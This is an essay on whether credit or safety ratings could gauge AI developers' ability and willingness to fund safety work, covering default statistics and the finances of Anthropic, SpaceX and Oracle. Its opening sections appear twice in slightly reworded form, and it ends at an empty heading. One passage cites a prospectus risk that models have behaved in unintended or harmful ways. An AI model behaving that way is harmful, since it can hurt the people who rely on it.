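# Independent credit and safety ratings of AI developers and their funding for safety work

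## What is a rating, and what would a rating of an AI developer have to measure?

Outsiders grade AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, in two ways. Credit rating agencies publish credit ratings, which are graded opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Research groups and nonprofits publish safety ratings, which are graded opinions on how well a developer identifies and controls the harms its AI could cause. Neither kind is designed mainly to assess whether a developer can afford to keep paying for safety work, and whether it will. Safety work means research, testing and monitoring that aim to prevent harm from AI. Spending on it is hard to rate because people disagree about what counts as safety work.

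A pension fund that holds bonds from 500 companies can't interview 500 finance directors, and it would be wasteful for every other fund to try. A rating agency saves them the effort by investigating each company once, grading it on a published scale, and letting everyone read the result. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024), from one of the largest agencies, describes the usual process. A company asks for a rating, analysts study its accounts and meet its managers, a committee votes on the grade, and the agency publishes it and keeps monitoring the company. The grade is an opinion about relative risk. An AA rating means that the agency considers a bond less likely to default than one rated BBB, but it doesn't promise a specific probability of default or recommend buying the bond.

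S&P Global Ratings (2025) also says in its current definitions that it does not audit companies and has no duty to verify what they tell it. This is tolerable for credit ratings because auditors have normally checked the accounts that analysts start from. Someone rating safety spending would not have that help, because accounting standards don't require companies to report such spending as a separate line.

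Agencies call a rating solicited when the company asked for it, and unsolicited when the agency grades the company without being asked, usually from public information. Under the issuer-pays model, the company pays the agency that rates it. This creates a conflict of interest, but it also gives analysts access to meetings and documents that the public never sees, and lets the agency publish its grades for free.

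### The credit scale and its record

S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs subdivide the grades from AA to CCC. Each step is called a notch, so a move from BB+ to BBB- is one notch up. Ratings of BBB- or better (Baa3 at Moody's, a rival agency) are investment grade. Lower ratings are speculative grade, or junk.

The table shows how often companies at each grade later defaulted. The figures come from S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), which covers 1981 to 2024.

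| Grade | S&P's view of the borrower's capacity to pay | Defaulted within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Extremely strong | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| AA | Very strong | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| A | Strong | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| BBB | Adequate | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | Less vulnerable in the near term | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
| B | More vulnerable, but able to pay now | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
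| CCC to C | Vulnerable now, or close to default | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% |

Default risk differs little among the top ratings, then rises steeply further down the scale. About one A-rated company in 250 defaulted within five years, compared with roughly one in six rated B. AAA has a slightly higher five-year default rate than AA, but defaults at the top are so rare that a handful of cases can reverse the order. The rates also change slowly from year to year. Sheridan (2026), in *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*, gives a five-year rate of 2.31% for BBB- from the following year's edition, compared with 2.40% in the earlier one.

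Default risk rises only slightly at the investment-grade line. Over five years, 2.40% of companies rated BBB- defaulted, compared with 2.90% of those rated BB+, one notch lower. The increase from BBB to BBB-, both investment grade, was more than twice as large. The line matters mostly because many funds set a minimum grade for what they will hold, so a company that crosses the line gains or loses buyers. Access to those buyers is why a developer might want a rating. According to Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026), bankers for both companies were pressing in September 2026 for quick investment-grade ratings, which would open the corporate bond market to the companies.

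S&P measures how well its grades rank borrowers by risk of default with a Gini ratio, which would be zero if the grades had no predictive value and 100% if they ranked borrowers perfectly. The long-run average is 82.9% over one year and 71.7% over five. That is a strong record, though it includes some bad misses, such as Silicon Valley Bank, which still held a BBB+ rating a year before it failed in March 2023. The decline over longer periods is a concern for rating safety funding, because a research programme needs money for years and an AI developer's finances can change a lot within a single year.

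The same letter grade can mean different things in different fields. S&P Global puts the five-year default rate for AAA-rated structured finance (securities backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages) at 3.49%, about ten times the rate for AAA companies. Results also differ between agencies. KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, found that its ratings below investment grade had a ten-year default rate nearly 18 times that of its investment-grade ratings, compared with about 11 times in S&P's figures. The two studies cover different periods and borrowers, so they don't establish which agency is better. These differences show that a grade's meaning depends on its record of outcomes. A new rating of safety funding would have no such record, so readers could learn very little from an "A" for the first several years.

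### Ability and willingness

S&P defines a credit rating, for both companies and governments, as an opinion on a borrower's ability and willingness to pay. Willingness usually matters less for companies, because lenders can sue a company that has the money but refuses to pay, and can often push it into bankruptcy. Governments are harder to force, and they have more room to choose. Moody's lists the ability to cut spending or raise taxes to service debt among the features that set governments apart from other debtors. Whether a government uses that power for its creditors' benefit is a political decision, so analysts assess willingness separately from ability. Capital Intelligence Ratings' *Sovereign Rating Methodology* (2018), for instance, treats ability to repay as often an economic issue and considers willingness apart from it.

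Safety work looks more like government debt than like company debt in this respect. No lender holds a claim on next year's safety research, and a developer that drops a project has usually broken no contract. (Where a law or a contract does require some particular test, willingness matters less, because someone can enforce it.) A rating of safety funding would therefore need to cover two things:

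- **Capacity**: a developer's financial ability to keep paying for safety work, including in bad years.
- **Commitment**: its willingness to pay for that work, as shown by binding rules and past conduct.

A developer with enormous profits may spend almost nothing on safety, and one whose founders care about little else may run out of cash. Averaging creditworthiness and safety into one grade would put both companies somewhere in the middle and hide the difference between them.

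A bond specifies how much the borrower owes and by what date, so everyone can see when the borrower has failed to pay, and S&P can count defaults. But nobody has fixed how much safety work an AI developer owes, so a rater would have to decide what counts as failing to deliver it. The easiest case is a published promise that the developer fails to keep. A safety budget that shrinks while the company grows is harder to judge, particularly if no one outside the company knew the original budget.

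Credit agencies have had to deal with evasive borrowers, and two of their categories seem useful for rating AI developers. The first is selective default, S&P's grade for a borrower that stops paying one class of debt but keeps paying the rest. A developer in trouble might well stop funding its safety teams while still paying its banks and suppliers of computing power on time. The second is the distressed exchange, in which a struggling borrower persuades its lenders to accept materially less than it originally promised. S&P counts this as a default even though the lenders agreed to it, and such exchanges made up 59.3% of defaults in 2024. The equivalent for safety would be a developer that keeps a safety team's name and headcount but moves its people onto product work, which a rater would miss if they checked only whether the team still existed.

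### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A developer may be able to repay its lenders but not to pay for all its planned safety work, and even if it can pay for that work, it may choose not to. Suppose that in a bad year a developer has $20 billion left after wages and other running costs. It owes $6 billion to lenders and $12 billion under purchase commitments (contracts to buy future computing capacity, power or chips) that it can't cancel. It can repay its lenders, but after it meets both obligations, only $2 billion remains for the $3 billion of safety work it had planned. These figures don't show whether it will spend that $2 billion on safety or on training its next model.

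Credit analysts would be right to give this company a decent grade. Being able to cut its safety budget easily even counts in its favour, because it could use that money to pay its debts. Moody's notes a government's power to curb expenditure for the same reason. Lenders and safety researchers compete for the same cash in bad years, although their interests align when there is enough for everyone.

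So a credit rating is only weak evidence of a developer's capacity to fund safety work. A very low grade is a bad sign, because a bankrupt company will struggle to fund research of any kind. A high grade shows only that lenders are likely to be paid. A young company might also have a speculative-grade rating because its profits are uncertain, yet hold enough cash from its shareholders to fund its safety teams for years.

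Rating agencies are careful to limit what a rating covers. S&P Global Ratings' *How We Rate Sovereigns* (2019) restricts a government's rating to its debts to commercial creditors and excludes what the government owes to other governments or the International Monetary Fund. If a rating of one kind of debt doesn't cover another kind, it certainly doesn't cover spending that isn't debt.

### Who would use the answers

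Lenders need the first answer to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Shareholders also care about it, but they have more reason than lenders to ask about the other two. They will bear the cost of any large safety programme the developer has promised, and the losses if it neglects the programme and its AI causes a disaster.

Business customers already use credit ratings to judge whether a supplier or partner will meet its financial obligations. A hospital that builds its record-keeping on a developer's model could use a grade on safety funding in a similar way, because it needs the developer to keep testing and monitoring the model throughout the contract. If that looked doubtful, the hospital could choose another supplier or ask for stronger terms. Insurers that cover harm caused by AI could use the same grade to set premiums or refuse cover. I expect both groups to want capacity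 and commitment reported separately, because a customer can address weak commitment by writing a requirement into the contract but can do much less about a developer's lack of money.

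## What is a rating, and what would a rating of an AI developer have to measure?

Outsiders publish two kinds of graded opinions on AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Credit rating agencies publish credit ratings, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Research groups and nonprofits publish safety ratings, which assess how well a developer identifies and controls the harms its AI could cause. Neither kind focuses on whether a developer can afford to keep paying for safety work, or whether it will. Safety work means research, testing and monitoring that aim to prevent harm from AI. People disagree about exactly what counts as safety work, which makes spending on it hard to rate.

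Ratings save investors from each having to investigate the same companies. A pension fund that holds bonds from 500 companies can't interview 500 finance directors, so an agency investigates each company once, grades it on a published scale, and makes the grade public. S&P Global Ratings, one of the largest agencies, describes the usual process in its *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024). A company asks for a rating, analysts study it and meet its managers, a committee votes on the grade, and the agency publishes the grade and keeps monitoring the company. The grade is a relative opinion. The agency considers an AA bond less likely to default than a BBB bond, but it doesn't guarantee a specific probability of default or advise investors to buy.

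The agency also takes much of its information on trust. S&P Global Ratings (2025) says in its current definitions that it does not audit the information it receives and has no duty to verify it. This is tolerable for credit ratings because auditors have normally checked the accounts that analysts start from. Someone rating safety spending would not have audited figures to start from, because accounting standards don't require companies to report that spending separately.

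A rating is solicited when the company asks for it, and unsolicited when the agency rates the company on its own initiative, usually from public information. Under the issuer-pays model, the company pays the agency that rates it. This creates a conflict of interest, but it can also give analysts information that the public never sees, and it lets the agency publish its ratings for free.

### The credit scale and its record

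S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs subdivide the grades from AA to CCC. Each step is called a notch, so a move from BB+ to BBB- is one notch up. Ratings of BBB- or better (Baa3 at Moody's, a rival agency) are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk.

The table shows how often companies at each grade later defaulted. The figures cover 1981 to 2024 and come from S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025).

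| Grade | S&P's view of the borrower's capacity to pay | Defaulted within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Extremely strong | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| AA | Very strong | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| A | Strong | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| BBB | Adequate | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | Less vulnerable in the near term | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
| B | More vulnerable, but able to pay now | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
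| CCC to C | Vulnerable now, or close to default | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% |

Default risk differs little among the highest ratings, then rises steeply further down the scale. About one in 250 A-rated companies defaulted within five years, compared with roughly one in six B-rated companies. The observed five-year default rate is slightly higher for AAA than for AA, but defaults at the top are so rare that a handful of cases can reverse the order. The rates change slowly from one edition of the study to the next. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) reports a five-year rate of 2.31% for BBB- from the edition that runs to 2025, compared with 2.40% in the earlier edition.

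Default risk rises only slightly at the investment-grade line. Over five years, BBB- companies defaulted at a rate of 2.40% and BB+ companies, one notch lower, at 2.90%. The increase from BBB to BBB-, both investment grade, was more than twice as large. The line matters mostly because investors use it in their own rules. A fund may refuse to hold anything below it, so a company that crosses the line gains or loses buyers. That gives a developer a reason to want a rating. Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that bankers for both companies were pressing in September 2026 for quick investment-grade ratings to gain access to the corporate bond market.

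S&P uses a Gini ratio to measure how well its ratings rank borrowers. The ratio would be zero if the ratings had no predictive value and 100% if the ranking were perfect. Its long-run average is 82.9% over one year and 71.7% over five. That is a strong record, but it includes some bad misses. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, still held a BBB+ rating a year before it failed in March 2023. The decline over longer periods should concern anyone who wants to rate safety funding, because a research programme needs money for years and an AI developer's finances can change a lot in a single year.

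The same letter grade can also mean different things in different fields. S&P Global puts the five-year default rate for AAA-rated structured finance (securities backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages) at 3.49%, about ten times the rate for AAA companies. Results also differ between agencies. KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, found that its ratings below investment grade had a ten-year default rate nearly 18 times that of its investment-grade ratings, compared with about 11 times in S&P's figures. The two studies cover different periods and borrowers, so the difference doesn't show that one agency is better. A grade gets its meaning from a record of outcomes, and a new rating of safety funding would start without one, so readers could learn very little from an "A" for the first several years.

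### Ability and willingness

S&P defines a credit rating, for both companies and governments, as an opinion on a borrower's ability and willingness to pay. Willingness usually matters less for companies, because lenders can go to court if a company has the money and refuses to pay. Governments are harder to force, and they also have more room to choose. Moody's lists the ability to cut spending or raise taxes to service debt among the features that set governments apart from other debtors. Whether a government uses that power for its creditors' benefit is a political decision, so analysts distinguish willingness from ability. Capital Intelligence Ratings' *Sovereign Rating Methodology* (2018), for instance, treats ability to repay as often an economic issue and considers willingness separately.

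Safety work looks more like government debt than company debt in this respect. No lender holds a claim on next year's safety research, and a developer can usually drop a project without breaking a contract. (Where a law or contract requires a particular test, willingness matters less because someone can enforce the requirement.) A rating of safety funding would therefore have to measure both a developer's financial ability to keep paying for safety work, including in bad years (capacity), and its willingness to pay, as shown by binding rules and past conduct (commitment).

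A developer can have a high capacity to fund safety work and little commitment to it, or the reverse. A company with enormous profits may spend almost nothing on safety, and a company whose founders care about little else may run out of cash. Averaging capacity and commitment into a single grade would place both companies near the middle and hide what each one lacks.

A bond states how much the borrower owes and when, so everyone can see a missed payment and S&P can count defaults. But no one has set how much safety work an AI developer must do, so a rater would have to decide what counts as failing to do it. The easiest case is a developer that breaks a published promise. A budget that shrinks while the company grows is harder to judge, particularly if no one outside the company knew the original budget.

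Some of the categories credit agencies use for evasive borrowers seem useful for rating AI developers. S&P assigns a grade of "selective default" to a borrower that stops paying one class of debt while it keeps paying the rest. A developer in trouble might well stop funding its safety teams while still paying its banks and suppliers of computing power on time. S&P also counts as a default any "distressed exchange", in which a struggling borrower gets its lenders to accept materially less than it originally promised. Such exchanges made up 59.3% of defaults in 2024. The equivalent for safety would be a developer that keeps a safety team's name and headcount but moves its people onto product work, which a rater would miss if it checked only that the team still existed.

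### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A rating of an AI developer would have to measure whether the developer can repay its lenders, whether it can pay for safety work, and whether it will. The answers can differ. Suppose that in a bad year a developer has $20 billion left after wages and other running costs. It owes $6 billion to lenders and $12 billion under purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy future computing capacity, power or chips. It can't cancel these contracts. The developer can repay its lenders, but after meeting both obligations it has only $2 billion left, less than the $3 billion it had planned to spend on safety work. These figures don't show whether it will spend that $2 billion on safety or on training its next model.

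Credit analysts could reasonably give this company a decent grade. Being able to cut its safety budget easily even counts in its favour, much as a government's power to cut spending does, because a borrower can use the money it saves to pay its debts. The company has enough cash for both lenders and safety researchers in good years, but they compete for it in bad ones.

A credit rating is weak evidence of a developer's capacity to fund safety work. A very low grade is a bad sign, because a bankrupt company will struggle to fund research of any kind. But a young company might have a speculative-grade rating because its profits are uncertain, and still hold enough cash from its shareholders to fund its safety teams for years. A high grade shows only that lenders will probably be repaid.

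Rating agencies limit what a rating covers. S&P Global Ratings' *How We Rate Sovereigns* (2019) restricts a government's rating to its debts to commercial creditors, and excludes what it owes to other governments or to the International Monetary Fund. If a rating doesn't cover every kind of debt, it doesn't cover spending that isn't debt.

### Who would use the answers

Lenders mainly need to know whether a developer will repay them, so they can decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Shareholders have more reason to ask about safety funding, because they bear the cost of a large safety programme and also the losses if the developer neglects safety and its AI causes a disaster. A grade could help them decide whether to buy the shares and how to vote on the company's rules.

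Businesses already use credit ratings to judge whether a partner will meet its financial obligations. A hospital that builds its record-keeping on a developer's model could use a grade on safety funding in a similar way. It needs the developer to keep testing and monitoring the model throughout the contract, and it could choose another supplier if that looked doubtful. Insurers who cover harm from AI could use the same grade to set premiums or refuse cover. Both would probably want a developer's capacity to fund safety work reported separately from its commitment to doing so, since a customer can address weak commitment by writing a requirement into the contract but can do much less about a developer's lack of money.

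A rating can help a regulator know where to look. If the regulator doubts a developer's capacity to fund safety work, it might make the developer set money aside in advance. Doubts about commitment are more of a reason to send inspectors. Staff perhaps have the most personal stake. A safety researcher choosing between two job offers wants to know whether the team will still exist in three years and whether it will get the compute (computing capacity) its experiments need.

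### The developers to rate

AI developers get their money in very different ways, and each would pose a different problem for a rater. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, and Meta develops its AI inside a company that earns most of its revenue from advertising. In both cases, capacity depends largely on the parent company, which is rich. Commitment is harder to rate, because the parent decides each year how much the unit gets, and its public accounts cover many businesses besides AI. Credit analysts face a similar problem, and S&P's method for rating companies includes a step for the influence of a group or government on the borrower.

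SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. To list in the United States, both first had to file a registration document, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so outsiders can now read financial details that the companies had kept private. A rater would need to separate xAI's finances from the cost of SpaceX's rockets and satellites. Anthropic is a simpler case because nearly all of its business is AI, but that also means it has no older business to fall back on in a bad year.

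OpenAI was still unlisted in early December 2026. Until it lists, an outside rater must rely on what the company chooses to release, press reports, or access that OpenAI grants. Such access would normally mean a solicited rating.

Chinese developers vary in their ownership and origins. Alibaba is a large listed group, while DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Government influence may matter as much as any parent company's. State support could keep a developer funded through a bad year, and state priorities could determine how much of the money goes to safety. A rater would have to judge both, probably with less cooperation from the company and fewer public documents than in the American cases.

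## What do today's credit ratings say about AI developers?

By early December 2026, SpaceX had credit ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the three largest agencies. Anthropic's only rating, one notch below investment grade, came from KBRA, a smaller agency. OpenAI had no rating from a major agency, but S&P had cut Oracle's rating, partly because so much of Oracle's business depends on supplying OpenAI with computing capacity.

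### Anthropic

KBRA rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026. The rating became public only in October, when the *Financial Times* reported on documents it had seen. According to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026), Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, its adjusted operating income, an annualised revenue figure for the first quarter and a forecast for the second. It did not provide free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) or EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which are basic inputs to most credit analysis. KBRA estimated both and used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

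A BB+ reached this way is weaker evidence than a BB+ for a company with ten years of audited accounts, and it could be too harsh or too generous. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic forecast $10.9 billion of revenue for the second quarter and took in about $11.5 billion. But its obligations under leases that had not yet started, mostly for computing capacity, also rose from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321 billion at the end of June, according to *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (The Business Times, 2026).

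AIR Platforms, a ten-person start-up that uses AI to estimate credit ratings, rated Anthropic BBB and OpenAI BB+ in October. AIR did not have full accounts either. Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026) explains that AIR starts from public information and uses AI to fill the gaps. AIR estimated EBITDA at 5.4% of revenue for Anthropic and minus 33.3% for OpenAI, against a median of 43.3% for seven large technology companies. The two raters, both with partial data, placed Anthropic two notches apart, on opposite sides of the investment-grade line.

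None of the three big agencies had published a rating of Anthropic by 23 November, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026), and managers of large bond funds expected one in the BB range, which is below investment grade. But in early December the data-centre developer TeraWulf was preparing a $5 billion junk bond for a site that Anthropic will rent, and Boursorama's *TeraWulf envisage de lever 5 milliards de dollars via une émission obligataire* reports that the sale relied on Anthropic soon receiving an investment-grade rating.

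### SpaceX and Oracle

On 18 June 2026, six days after SpaceX listed its shares, Moody's rated it Baa1 (equivalent to BBB+), Fitch BBB+ and S&P BBB. Treasury & Risk (2026) had reported before the listing that all three agencies already rated the company investment grade.

These ratings provide little information about xAI, SpaceX's AI business. Moody's rated SpaceX using its method for telecommunications companies because the satellite internet service Starlink brings in most of SpaceX's revenue and earnings, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Moody's treated AI as a limit on the rating because the buildout needs a lot of capital, keeps free cash flow negative and has unpredictable returns. If SpaceX ever needed to defend its rating, an obvious way would be to spend less on AI, which could include cutting xAI's safety staff.

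SpaceX's Baa1 rating looks generous by older standards. Advisor Perspectives (2026) points out that Moody's gave the chipmaker Nvidia the same rating almost a decade ago, when Nvidia had been public for 16 years and had more than $1 billion of free cash flow. SpaceX instead had large cash reserves, which GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* puts at $94 billion, against $66 billion of liabilities. Bond buyers were less impressed than the agencies, and SpaceX's first investment-grade bonds, worth $25 billion, fell in price as soon as trading began.

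S&P's view of Oracle is the closest thing to a major agency's published opinion on OpenAI. S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, and called OpenAI a "key credit risk". The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracts. S&P also expected Oracle's capital spending to reach $95 billion by 2027, up from its earlier estimate of $60 billion, with the revenue arriving years later. If OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would have data centres it couldn't fill, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use much of their spare capacity themselves. The downgrade doesn't reveal how likely S&P thinks OpenAI is to fail.

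Even the rich parent companies have promised a growing share of their future cash to suppliers. KBRA's *AI Credit* covers seven large companies, including Alphabet and Meta, and treats their off-balance-sheet commitments as an increasingly important credit concern.

### What drives a rating of Anthropic

Press reports give conflicting figures for Anthropic's cash, debt and obligations. Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October 2026, and its later amendments resolve most of these conflicts.

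Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Radar Digital cites a larger figure from the final prospectus, $146.6 billion for September, but that includes the company's $15 billion credit line. Without it, the total is about $132 billion. NDTV Profit cites $96 billion, which probably excludes short-term investments.

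With its listing, Anthropic then raised $26 billion in a private placement, plus either $81.3 billion (Hindustan Times, 2026) or $93.5 billion (Radar Digital) in the public offering. The second figure is 15% higher, which is the usual size of the underwriters' option to sell extra shares, so it probably includes those shares. If the larger figure is right, Anthropic would have had roughly $250 billion available after the listing, before subtracting fees and any proceeds that went to founders selling their own shares.

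Some accounts, such as CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion*, report that Anthropic had no debt at the end of June. The Business Times found in the S-1 that Anthropic owes Amazon $6.2 billion in notes that can convert into shares, which is small compared with its cash. Estimates of Anthropic's market value range from $1.18 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and the larger one counts shares that it may have to issue. A company can't repay a loan with its market value, as GlobalCapital notes, though a high share price makes it easier to raise money by selling more shares.

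Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable. Its operating loss over the same period was $693 million, and it made a small operating profit in the second quarter. One profitable quarter is a very short record, though, and the operating loss for 2025 was more than $8 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* adds that two customers provided nearly a quarter of 2025 revenue and that many large clients had no long-term contract.

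Anthropic's obligations worry lenders most. The final prospectus puts them at $900.9 billion, including both leases and purchase commitments. The 2 November amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, of which only about $320 billion was purchase commitments, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Both totals exclude $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under contracts with no fixed amount. Earlier estimates of $518 billion and $807 billion covered different sets of contracts, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating them as interchangeable.

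Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the $900 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045, so one fund manager was wrong to describe the $900 billion as spending over "the next couple of years". About $186 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate.

A rough calculation shows why lenders can be relaxed about next year and nervous about 2030. Suppose revenue stopped growing and stayed at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion. By the end of 2030 Anthropic would have taken in about $286 billion, which is $166 billion less than its commitments for the period. The $250 billion would cover that gap and leave about $84 billion. But partner fees and marketing took 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, on figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing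 shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that rate they would use up another $54 billion, leaving $30 billion for more than four years of wages and everything else, including the part of safety work that isn't compute. If revenue doubled instead, it would exceed the commitments by about $120 billion. (This ignores interest, new fundraising and any contracts that Anthropic manages to cancel.)

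Tony Trzcinka, a bond portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told The Business Times that the company's balance sheet supports an investment-grade rating at its current level of debt. He expected the rating to depend on how agencies view the commitment schedule, the short operating history and the "circular counterparty relationships". Google and Amazon, for example, own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing capacity and distribute its models. A fall in demand for AI could hurt a developer and its backers at the same time, so the backers may be least able to support the developer when it most needs help.

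### What a better rating is worth

The interest rate on Anthropic's $15 billion credit line depends on its credit rating. Anthropic pays 0.75 percentage points over a benchmark rate if it is rated A and 1.25 points if it is rated BBB-. If it borrowed the full amount, the difference would be $75 million a year, or about a day and a half of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. Both ratings are investment grade, so this figure doesn't measure the cost of a junk rating.

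Falling below investment grade would probably cost Anthropic far more, because it would shut the company out of a much larger bond market. The US investment-grade market is worth $8.6 trillion and the junk market about $1.7 trillion, according to NDTV Profit. A company that wants to borrow tens of billions of dollars a year could strain the junk market. On $50 billion of bonds, each extra percentage point of interest costs $500 million a year.

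An investment-grade rating would also free Anthropic and its backers from promises they have made to lenders. The banks would release the guarantees and claims on assets that secure Anthropic's credit line if at least two of the three big agencies gave it that rating. Google is backing Anthropic's 20-year lease at TeraWulf's Kentucky site. That backing ends once Anthropic has held an investment-grade rating for three months, according to *Milliarden-Anleihe für den Anthropic-Campus*.

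### Why junior chip debt costs more

Much of the borrowing for Anthropic's chips doesn't appear as Anthropic's own debt. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose lease payments service the loans. The first such deal, worth $35 billion, closed in mid-2026. It had about $31 billion of senior debt, which is repaid first, and about $4.5 billion of junior debt, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The senior debt pays 5.75% and the junior debt 8.5%. The 2.75-point difference adds about $124 million a year in interest on the junior debt.

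Junior lenders charge more partly because they are second in line. But Broadcom, which helps make the chips, also guarantees the senior debt, promising to cover the shortfall if the chips are worth less than the senior lenders are owed. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying soon after the deal and the chips sold for half of the $35 billion. The senior lenders would get all $17.5 billion, and Broadcom would owe them the remaining $13.5 billion. The junior lenders would get nothing from the sale.

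Without Broadcom's guarantee, the senior lenders in this example would lose 44% of their money. Being first in line doesn't protect them much, because the junior debt absorbs only the first 13% or so of losses. So the guarantee probably accounts for much of the gap in interest rates, but this can't be confirmed, because there is no price for the same senior debt without a guarantee.

The senior debt reflects Broadcom's credit more than Anthropic's. Most of the $35 billion package was rated investment grade, while Anthropic itself was rated BB+. Judging a developer's capacity to fund safety work from a deal's rating therefore requires knowing who guaranteed the deal.

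Lenders to the second deal are more exposed to Anthropic. The companies announced the $63 billion deal in October. Bloomberg had earlier reported a plan for $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, which would make junior debt 30% of the borrowing, compared with about 13% in the first deal. Hindustan Times reported that by late November, junior debt from Anthropic's financings was trading at yields above 10%.

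### Do the ratings consider safety, liability or regulation?

Press accounts of the SpaceX ratings focus on cash, debt, Starlink, the cost of AI and Elon Musk's control of the company. They don't report that the agencies discussed harm from AI, legal liability for it or AI regulation, though the agencies' full reports may do so. Of the reported reasons, Musk's control is the one most closely related to the company's conduct. Fitch treated it as a constraint on the rating, according to AllMind AI's *SpaceX receives BBB+ rating from Fitch for notes offering*.

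Rating agencies generally consider accidents, lawsuits and new laws when these could materially reduce a borrower's ability to pay. The Californian utility PG&E lost its investment-grade ratings in January 2019 as it faced huge claims over wildfires, and it filed for bankruptcy the same month. A harm that never costs the company money has little effect on its credit rating, even if it hurts many people.

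Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors, the first of which is that its models have behaved, and may again behave, in unintended or harmful ways (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). A credit analyst would ask how much such behavior could cost the company in damages, lost customers or restrictions on sales. Good safety work might lower those costs and so support the rating, but an analyst would have trouble estimating by how much.

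Regulation could lower a developer's credit rating while making its AI safer. If a government ordered developers to slow down, a developer's revenue might fall short of plan while its payments for computing capacity continued on schedule. Boursorama reports that institutional investors became less enthusiastic about data-centre shares in the third quarter of 2026, amid worries about an existential threat from AI and a possible slowdown in its development.

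Other raters give conduct more weight. In June 2026, the same month SpaceX received investment-grade credit ratings, the index company MSCI gave it the lowest possible rating for environmental, social and governance risks, according to ESG Post's *SpaceX shares slide after MSCI assigns lowest ESG rating*.

### Who gets paid first

Anthropic's safety budget is much easier to cut than most of its other bills, whatever credit rating it gets. The table lists some of the main claims on its cash. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports the supplier terms, which come from a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026. The Business Times reports the terms of the credit line and the Amazon notes.

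| Claim | Amount | Can Anthropic avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank credit line | Up to $15 billion | No, once it has borrowed the money |
| Notes owed to Amazon | $6.2 billion on 30 June 2026 | Only if the notes convert into shares |
| Google computing services | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | No. It must pay any shortfall if it uses less |
| Amazon computing services | $110 billion by April 2036 | No. Similar terms apply |
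| Microsoft computing services | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | About $161.2 billion | Largely not, except in a default |
| xAI computing capacity | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Mostly yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Safety work | No fixed amount | Yes, except where a law or contract requires it |

In a bad year, managers would start with whatever they could cut without penalty. They could end the xAI contract, slow hiring or reduce research. But if they used less of Google's capacity than they had promised to buy, they would have to pay Google the difference. They could cut safety work without paying a penalty, and much of the harm might not appear for years.

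Bankruptcy would make the order of payment stricter. Secured lenders would have first claim on the assets pledged to them. Suppliers could claim damages for broken contracts alongside other unsecured creditors, and shareholders would get whatever was left. A safety team would have no claim of its own, although its members could claim unpaid wages.

Anthropic runs all its work on a single pool of compute and doesn't disclose how it divides it, according to Tom's Hardware. When customers want more than the company can supply, as they did in the first half of 2026, any chip running a safety experiment could be earning revenue instead. If demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the capacity it had ordered, so safety researchers could use idle chips at little extra cost. That could protect some experiments even while the company was cutting staff. But the teams training the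 next model would want the same chips, and a company with falling revenue would have a strong reason to give those teams priority.

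## What do today's safety ratings measure?

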